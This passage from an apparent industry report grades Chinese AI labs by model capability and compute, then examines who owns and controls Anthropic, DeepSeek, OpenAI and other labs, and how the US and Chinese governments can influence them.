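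Z.ai's GLM-5.3, out by August, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai improved it with more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. Improving the model without enlarging it suits Z.ai's business, because a larger model would be harder for customers to run on their own hardware. Z.ai pays outside companies for much of its compute and is also building a data centre. The United States has restricted exports to Z.ai since January 2025. Early in 2026, Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips, though its largest models are probably 10 to 100 times that size.

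DeepSeek and Z.ai are both close to the one-year line. On UK AISI's hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude models from November 2025 or February 2026, depending on the length of the task. GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2, and in October it scored the same on the Intelligence Index as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. So both labs probably have models slightly better than the best of December 2025. However, both models scored 12 points lower than Kimi K3, and hacking tests are weak evidence of general ability. Both labs are therefore classed as near-frontier, but this is in doubt.

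### MiniMax

Yan Junjie, who had worked at the facial-recognition company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in 2021. The company rents its compute. It earns about 70% of its revenue from consumers, mainly through the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, and 73% of its 2025 revenue came from abroad.

MiniMax divides a small research budget between language and media. Its language model M2.5, released in February 2026, has 230 billion parameters but activates only about 10 billion, which makes it cheap to run and popular with developers. At the end of July it released H3, which generates up to 15 seconds of video with sound. Neither is evidence that MiniMax has a general-purpose model within a year of the leaders. It is probably a model builder, though a newer language model could change that.

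### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced LongCat-2.0 on June 30, 2026, and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. If this is true, a Chinese company can pre-train a competitive large model without Nvidia chips.

Meituan had experience with large models before LongCat-2.0. Its LongCat team dates to 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The team's LongCat-Flash model, from September 2025, had 560 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, as 82.7%, compared with 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 82.1% for Kimi K2.

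LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and can take in a million tokens at a time. It activates between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token, 48 billion on average. The number varies because some of the model's experts do no computation and return their input unchanged. A router learns to send easy tokens to more of these experts, which leaves more computation for hard tokens.

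Meituan published the model's weights in early July under a licence that allows free commercial use, so anyone with enough hardware can confirm its size and design and measure its ability. But the weights don't show which chips Meituan used to train the model, so outsiders have only the company's word for that, and for the amount of training data and the size of the cluster.

Meituan has worded that claim in different ways. Its English model card, *LongCat-2.0*, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", which are large, tightly connected groups of specialised AI chips, and does not give the chips' country of origin. At the launch, the company referred more specifically to a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", as quoted in The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. 杨 (2026) gives the same number in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*.

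Meituan has not named the manufacturer, but it is most likely Huawei. Shen reports that Meituan used Huawei's communication library to keep training stable. The library passes data between Huawei's Ascend chips, so a company without those chips would have little use for it. Developers have inferred from details such as the memory size and network speed that the chip was the Ascend 910C, but xyzlabs points out that neither company has confirmed this. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) adds that three Chinese chipmakers, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX, confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0, which means their chips can run the finished model, not that they were used to train it.

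The published numbers are another check. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, pre-training would take about 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the European legal threshold. Meituan reported a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day, so the run would have taken at most 35 days, or 1.75 million chip-days on 50,000 chips. That roughly matches the "millions of accelerator-days" on the model card.

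The efficiency figures fit less well. At a trillion tokens a day, each of the 50,000 chips would complete about 67 trillion useful operations a second. A 910C can in theory perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so utilisation would be about 9%. xyzlabs reports more than 30%. Using chips weaker than the 910C would explain part of the difference. So would training on very long texts, because the rule of thumb leaves out most of the extra attention computation they need. The claim could still be true, but an outside engineer would want to see the training logs.

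If the lower figure is right, the run was possible but inefficient. At 35% utilisation, H100s would need about 330,000 chip-days for the same 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth as many as Meituan's run used. Much of Meituan's engineering aimed to reduce this inefficiency. It reported cutting the daily failure rate by more than 70%, making training 1.5 times as efficient, and never having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

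Huawei trained a model with more than a trillion parameters on Chinese chips before Meituan did. In 2023, it used 512 of its Ascend 910s to train PanGu-Σ, which has 1.085 trillion parameters. But it used only 329 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the number Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. LongCat-2.0's training run was therefore new in its length and scale. Six days before the launch, Wu and colleagues had guessed that Chinese labs rarely pre-train large models on Chinese chips, and one exception doesn't disprove that.

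LongCat-2.0 was good but not among the best. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 88.9, against 94.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meituan measured most of its own scores but took many of its competitors' scores from their own reports, so the test conditions may differ. Meituan compared the model overall with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then four months old.

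Developers also used LongCat-2.0 heavily before they knew who had made it. Its high ranking on OpenRouter in June came from an anonymous preview, Owl Alpha, which ranked second by monthly use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. xyzlabs considers this more convincing than the benchmarks because developers were choosing the model for real work. xyzlabs also describes the use as paid, but companies have usually offered anonymous previews on OpenRouter for free.

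On November 2 Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which is the same size and can also interpret images. The company again said it had used only Chinese chips. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) describes how Meituan dealt with each chip's small memory by keeping most communication inside tightly connected groups of chips. In one long-text training task, this and other changes raised the speed per chip by 86% over a standard method. Meituan's own results, reported in Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026), place LongCat-2.5 between two Anthropic models from May and July, a lag of roughly four to six months.

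Meituan released a second model within about four months, which shows that it is still funding this work, but how far it will go is less certain. In August its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory" and that its models would support its main business. A delivery company may reasonably stop at a model good enough for restaurants and couriers. Meituan is tentatively classed as a model builder, and would be a near-frontier lab if an independent test confirmed its own results.

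### Xiaomi, Huawei and smaller builders

Other Chinese companies have also moved into language models from different industries. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing models from scratch. The Chinese counterparts appear to be the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi, and Meituan.

Xiaomi also makes cars and household appliances, and it can use its MiMo models in all of them. It released its first large model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025. MiMo-V2-Pro, which has more than a trillion parameters, followed in March 2026 after Xiaomi had tested it anonymously on OpenRouter, as Meituan later did with LongCat. In July, Xiaomi was among the most used developers on OpenRouter. It moved quickly from small models to a trillion parameters, but it still lacks broad independent results near those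 of the leaders, so it counts as a model builder.

Huawei matters more to other labs as a chipmaker than as a competitor. Its Pangu models mainly serve industrial customers and show what its Ascend chips can do. In 2025 it described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model that it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Huawei gets first access to its own chips, an advantage few model developers have, but it can't sell the chips it uses for Pangu.

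StepFun, iFlytek and SenseTime are model builders with narrower businesses. StepFun, founded in 2023 by former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin, supplies models for phones and cars. Its Step 3.5 Flash model, released in February 2026, activates 11 billion of its 196 billion parameters. iFlytek began with speech recognition and now sells its Spark models to schools, hospitals and government offices. It trains them on Huawei chips. SenseTime moved from facial recognition to its SenseNova models and also sells computing capacity.

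### The six start-ups of 2024

In 2024, Chinese investors and journalists called six start-ups the country's "AI tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time, was not among them. The first four still train their own large models, but Baichuan and 01.AI have stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models.

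Kai-Fu Lee, formerly the head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and investors valued it at over $1 billion within eight months. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on the best-known leaderboard based on user votes. Lee said the training run cost about $3 million and used 2,000 chips. Three months later, much of the company's pre-training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee argued that only large companies could afford to keep training the biggest models. 01.AI then turned to helping businesses use other labs' models, especially DeepSeek's.

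Baichuan also had experience and early funding. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had created the search engine Sogou, and the company raised 5 billion yuan ($690 million) in 2024. It worked on general models, finance and medicine at once. In 2025 it closed most of the finance work, several co-founders left, and Wang admitted that the company had spread itself too thinly. It now concentrates on medicine. Its medical model Baichuan-M2, from August 2025, is a further trained version of Alibaba's Qwen, so it is evidence of skill in post-training but not in pre-training.

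DeepSeek made both companies' position much worse by publishing the weights of V3 and R1, which gave customers a better model than Yi-Lightning for free. The platform companies had also cut their prices sharply in 2024 and could afford to lose money for longer. After that, paying to train another base model made sense only for a start-up that had a good chance of beating the free models or some other way to finance the attempt.

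Among the surviving labs, Z.ai had government and business customers and MiniMax had paying users abroad, which helped both companies list their shares. Moonshot had a harder time, as its Kimi chatbot lost much of its early lead to DeepSeek and Doubao in 2025. The company cut its advertising, went back to pre-training and released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that July. 01.AI had also once trained a good model cheaply, but Moonshot's investors kept paying for larger base models until one succeeded.

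### How many labs there are

Gul contrasted three American contenders with dozens of Chinese companies. Dozens do release models, and by the end of March 2025 China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services, though many used other companies' models. Far fewer companies train large models of their own. The table lists 14, and adding miHoYo and Ant Group, a payments company that released a trillion-parameter model in October 2025, would bring the total to 16. A wider search would find a few more.

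Only five of the 14 are near-frontier labs, and three of those are in doubt. A strict count would leave China with two, while a count that included the doubtful three and accepted Meituan's own scores would give it six.

The evidence for ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and the smaller builders is older than the evidence for the other labs, so these companies may have newer models. ByteDance would lose its place if its newest model is no better than Seed 2.0 Pro. Whether DeepSeek and Z.ai keep their places depends on their next large models, because their current ones will fall behind the one-year line within months.

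| Lab | Grade | Model | Source of compute | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | near-frontier | Kimi K3.1 Pro | rented chips; plans its own data centres | December 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | near-frontier | Qwen4-Max | its own cloud and chips in Southeast Asia | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | near-frontier, in doubt | V4.1-Flash | mainly Nvidia chips; building its own data centres | October 2026 |
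| Z.ai | near-frontier, in doubt | GLM-5.3 | mostly outside suppliers; building a data centre | October 2026 |
| ByteDance (Seed) | near-frontier, in doubt | Seed 2.0 Pro | its own data centres and chips rented abroad | February 2026 |
| Meituan | model builder, in doubt | LongCat-2.5 | Chinese chips, according to Meituan | November 2026 |
| Tencent | model builder, in doubt | HY 2.0 | its own data centres and chips rented abroad | December 2025 to July 2026 |
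| MiniMax | model builder, in doubt | M2.5 | rented chips | February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | model builder | MiMo-V2-Pro | not public | March 2026 |
| Baidu | model builder | ERNIE 5.0 | its own data centres, with Nvidia and Kunlun chips | January 2026 |
| StepFun | model builder | Step 3.5 Flash | not public | February 2026 |
| iFlytek | model builder | Spark X1.5 | Huawei chips | November 2025 |
| SenseTime | model builder | SenseNova V6.5 | its own data centres | July 2025 |
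| Huawei | model builder | Pangu Ultra MoE | its own Ascend chips | May 2025 |

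## Who owns and controls the labs

A lab's largest owners don't always control it. Many labs sell shares without votes or give their founders shares with extra votes, so a founder with 2% of a company can have more say than an investor with 15%.

Shares entitle their owners to part of a company's value and any dividends. Votes matter more for control, because the people who hold them elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. A lab that rents its chips also depends on its suppliers, who can raise prices or favour another customer when a contract ends. A government can give a lab orders without owning any of it.

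A lab can be funded by one group of people and controlled by another. For example, Anthropic and DeepSeek both took billions from outside investors in 2026, while their founders kept control.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's registration filing sets out five classes of shares:

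| Class | Holders | Share of the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and other investors | yes | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, except where the law requires them |
| F | a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | none | 50.1% of the general vote |
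| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | none | elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | employees other than the founders | none | a few specified matters |

The founders' Class F share lets them decide almost everything that shareholders vote on, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new shares. Their financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. That makes about 1.7 billion for all seven, fewer than Amazon's 1.94 billion non-voting shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but this won't reduce the Class F share's votes.

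The founders can use that power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October, four of the trust's five seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

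On paper, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and replace Dario Amodei. The founders couldn't use their Class F share to remove those directors, because only the trust elects them. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares therefore probably matter more than their narrow voting rights suggest. Public shareholders can't overrule anyone, and according to the filing, their votes will generally not affect the result.

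The trust has also not always had the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It acts mainly by choosing and advising directors, which may be too slow when the company is about to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to let the board decide whether to release such a model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

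Some of the trust's powers may not be public. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) shortly before the filing, reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic hadn't disclosed. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops also found nothing in the company's certificate that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

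The founders also have some influence over the trust's side. They helped choose the first trustees, though trustees now elect their own successors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

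The trust will gain power when the founders leave, because its share doesn't expire. Once the Class F share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. A hostile buyer would then need more than one election to replace the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect, and still couldn't replace the trust's majority. For now, the founders run Anthropic, and the trust has a reserve power that it has never publicly used against them.

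### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the largest backer in its first round was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Investors had speculated that a state chip fund would lead the round. A second round, about twice as large as the first, followed in October.

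| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| From Liang | about 20 billion yuan | not reported |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL, its chairman and related funds | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
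| From the national AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| State-backed share of the money | 2% | 27% |

DeepSeek kept these investors from voting by placing them in limited partnerships. The partnerships hold the DeepSeek shares, not the investors themselves. One member of each partnership, the general partner, runs it and votes all of its shares. The investors, as limited partners, supply the money and share in any profit, but don't take part in decisions.

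*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) describes how this worked in the second funding round. Company records from November list 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Another of Liang's companies reduced its share of the partnership from 83.33% to 0.0001%. If that company is the general partner, as the arrangement suggests, it can control all the partnership's votes even with this tiny share.

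The company records also support the reported size of the round. Investors who put 105.5 billion yuan into a company worth 615.5 billion after the investment should own 17.1% of it, and the records show 17.3%.

The national AI fund was the only investor in the first round that didn't have to put its money into Liang's partnership or give up its votes. But about 1 billion yuan would have bought only 0.25% of DeepSeek, too little to influence any vote. The exception may have been more useful for getting information, because a direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company can ask to inspect its accounts.

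The state-backed share of the money rose sharply in the second round. 凤凰网, summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, names China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities among the contributors. Each put in 2 billion to 8 billion yuan.

State-backed investors supplied 27% of the money in the later round, in which investors bought 17.3% of DeepSeek. If all of them paid the same price, the state-backed investors got about 4.7% of the company. The first round adds about 0.2 percentage points, bringing their total to about 5%, and almost none of that carries a vote.

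By the same method, outside investors together own a little under a quarter of DeepSeek. Liang, his businesses and any staff who hold shares own the rest. Liang controls the votes and owns most of the equity, whereas Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes but only a small share of the equity. DeepSeek also has no known body like Anthropic's trust that could elect a board against its founder's wishes.

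A stock market listing would reveal more about the arrangement. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its state-backed investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. First-round investors agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists earlier, which gives them a reason to want a listing soon.

### OpenAI's foundation

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

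OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make employees and investors accept its decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem, since a lab loses much of its value if its researchers leave. But an outside review found that OpenAI's board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, and employees might respond differently if a board acted on clear evidence of danger.

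OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director. At the time of the conversion, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Later funding rounds have probably changed these proportions, but the foundation's power over the board doesn't depend on owning a majority of shares.

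The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is part of an agreement with California's attorney general, so it is more explicit than anything Stokel-Walker found at Anthropic. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The foundation is less independent than its legal powers suggest, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

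### Founders' votes at the other labs

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have no separate shareholders, so whoever controls the parent company controls the lab. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, though they own far less than half of its shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its shares. Elon Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its shares before the company merged with xAI and listed its shares. Those figures have since changed, but SpaceX kept a class of shares with extra votes, and Musk remains in control.

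Zuckerberg and Musk can therefore keep funding a lab through years of weak results without persuading other shareholders. Those shareholders also have little power to stop them from training or releasing a model.

Control varies more among the Chinese labs. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of its directors. ByteDance, which remains private, says global investors own about 60% of the company, its founder Zhang Yiming about 20% and employees the other 20%. Zhang's shares reportedly carry extra votes.

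Z.ai's shares have one vote each. Before it listed in Hong Kong, its investors included funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, has a class of shares with extra votes. Moonshot is private and has not published a full breakdown of its votes, so outsiders can't tell how much control its founder, Yang Zhilin, has kept after raising so much money.

Ownership and voting rights vary among the model builders. Founders hold shares with extra votes at Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan. Tencent has no such shares, and its largest shareholder, the Dutch-listed company Prosus, owns a little under a quarter of it. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give all their ordinary shares equal votes. Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union, though outsiders have long questioned how much power this gives them. State-owned China Mobile is the largest single shareholder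 of iFlytek, with about 10%.

### Suppliers and competitors as owners

Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, rent it chips, sell its models to their cloud customers and offer competing models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives the details from the final prospectus:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
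| Value at the offering price | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on its compute | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could grow to 23.6% if it converted all its remaining notes into shares. Amazon bought the notes in 2023 and 2024, and they convert at about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, each converted share would be worth about 16 to 40 times what Amazon paid.

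All of this stock is non-voting, but the two companies still have power over Anthropic. Customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, provided 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers can see its prices and terms and may put their own need for chips first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

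Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic also give them a reason to treat it well. If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic to help its own Nova models, it would probably lose more on its $161 billion investment than Nova could earn. Google's incentive is less clear because Gemini competes directly with Claude for the largest customers.

Several companies own parts of more than one competing lab. In Anthropic's offering, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other chip and cloud suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares, of which Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in it. Google has an interest in three of the leading and near-frontier labs besides its own. It owns part of Anthropic directly, has owned part of SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, since 2015, and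 supplies OpenAI with compute.

Chinese platform companies have also bought stakes in AI labs. Alibaba owned about 36% of Moonshot in early 2024 and about 13% of MiniMax before MiniMax's listing, and it also invested in Z.ai. It reportedly paid for part of the Moonshot stake with cloud credits. Later share sales have probably reduced these percentages, but Alibaba still stands to profit when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes customers from Alibaba's own Qwen models.

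Tencent has backed Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun as well as DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts Tencent's contribution to the second DeepSeek round at about 9.6%. With its first-round investment, this should give Tencent about 3.7% of DeepSeek, again without voting rights. Meituan, which trains its own LongCat models, also joined the round.

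These stakes allow a platform company to benefit from a competitor's success if its own lab falls behind. They also make the number of labs a poor guide to the number of independent owners in either country.

### What the American government can order

The US government has no known ownership stake in any leading American lab, but it can force one to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

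An executive order that month created a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The order says this isn't a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A lab may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request when officials can use export controls against it. Outsiders can't easily check how the framework works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

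The government also has power as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier out of defence contracts. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court had ruled in August against a parallel designation under another law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

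Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It can fight the government in public, win in one court and keep selling Claude to other customers, but it can still lose business while the case continues. SpaceX has more to lose from a similar dispute because the government also buys its rocket launches and satellite services.

### What the Chinese government can order

China's government can influence the labs through ownership, permits, laws and its power over state-owned customers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. Chinese media regulators hold similar stakes, known as "golden shares", in some of Alibaba's media businesses. The other two ByteDance directors can outvote the state's director, but the seat lets the state follow decisions from inside, and the other directors know that ignoring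 the state could bring trouble with regulators.

A company must pass a security assessment and register its service before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. National security law also requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and company law requires them to accommodate a Communist Party branch. These rules apply equally to Liang's DeepSeek and to companies with many state shareholders.

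Government bodies and state-owned companies can also cancel their orders. This would hurt Z.ai and iFlytek, which sell to such customers, more than ByteDance and MiniMax, which depend more on consumers.

The Chinese government is also seeking more control over AI exports, and on October 16 it proposed restrictions on 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

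A lab could therefore still sell access to its model from a data centre in China, but it might need a licence to install an unpublished model in Singapore. This could affect Alibaba, which keeps its best Qwen model private and has chips in Southeast Asia. Z.ai might need permission to install unpublished versions of its models for foreign governments. The final list may differ. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

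The draft, the travel limits on researchers and the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus show that the government treats leading AI companies as national assets. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

### Whether Chinese labs are state-directed

American critics often describe Chinese labs as arms of the state. The case rests on the government's many ways of influencing the labs and on how quickly state money has entered DeepSeek. A founder who needs permission to travel, register a chatbot and perhaps install a model abroad has good reason to do what officials want, even when no official has a vote in the company. Informal instructions leave few public records, so the lack of documented orders is weak evidence that officials don't give them.

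Chinese officials have reportedly put pressure on at least one lab's technical decisions. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, but technical problems delayed the model, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The officials influenced an important decision but didn't hold DeepSeek to it after the attempt failed.

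The ownership records suggest that Liang controls DeepSeek. He put in more money than any other first-round investor, kept the voting rights, and told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. State-backed investors put in 27% of the second round's money and accepted terms that gave them no say. China Mobile and China Telecom, which both invested, run large data-centre businesses, so they may also want DeepSeek as a customer.

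The labs' behaviour doesn't look centrally planned either. They hire one another's researchers, cut prices to win one another's customers and train many similar models at the same time. A government that directed their research would probably not let several labs short of chips duplicate so much work. It might still tolerate the waste if it thought competition produced better models, as it has in electric cars.

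Every Chinese lab is "state-directed" in the sense that the government can stop it from doing something, but since the June order that is also true of American labs. The public evidence doesn't support the label for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or ByteDance if it means that the government chooses which models a lab trains and how. That meaning is more plausible for Z.ai and iFlytek because they have state investors and customers, though the evidence shows that they depend on the state more than that the state directs them.

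The two governments still don't have equivalent power over their labs. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and explain its objections in public, while a Chinese lab would risk far more by doing either. China's government is therefore more likely to get its way without a formal order. Evidence that state-backed investors hold votes or board seats at DeepSeek, or that labs have dropped projects on official instructions, would strengthen the case for calling the Chinese labs state-directed.

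### Control lab by lab

The table covers the leaders, the near-frontier labs and MiniMax. The stakes shown for OpenAI, Moonshot and MiniMax predate more recent share sales, so the current percentages probably differ.

| Lab | Large owners | Who has the votes | Who supplies the compute | Government's main hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | founders have 50.1% of the general vote; the trust elects most directors | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | export controls, Pentagon designation |
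| OpenAI | its foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27% in 2025 | the foundation appoints all directors | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | pre-release access, agreement with California |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Page and Brin, just over half of Alphabet's votes | mostly Google | pre-release access |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% of Meta's votes | Meta and cloud companies | pre-release access |
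| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Musk | SpaceX | pre-release access, government contracts |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | public shareholders | a partnership of managers nominates most directors | its own cloud and data centres in Southeast Asia | golden shares in media businesses, draft export controls |
| Moonshot | its founders, Alibaba (about 36% in 2024), Tencent | not public | cloud companies | registration, draft export controls |
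| DeepSeek | Liang; outside investors a little under a quarter | Liang | mainly its own fleet | registration, state-backed investors with about 5% |
| Z.ai | its founders, public shareholders, local state funds | one vote per share | mostly outside suppliers | state investors and customers |
| ByteDance (Seed) | global investors about 60%, Zhang about 20%, staff about 20% | Zhang reportedly has extra votes | its own data centres and foreign cloud companies | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat there |
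| MiniMax | its founders, public shareholders, Alibaba (about 13% before listing) | some shares have extra votes | cloud companies | registration, draft export controls |

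## Few large labs in the United States, many smaller ones in China

The two countries have similar numbers of strong labs. By the grades above, the United States has three leaders and two near-frontier labs, while China has five near-frontier labs. But the top five Chinese labs have on average about a tenth as much compute as the top five American ones, and China has far more companies close behind its top five than the United States does. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts 15 to 20 Chinese companies that build models.

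### How the two industries took shape

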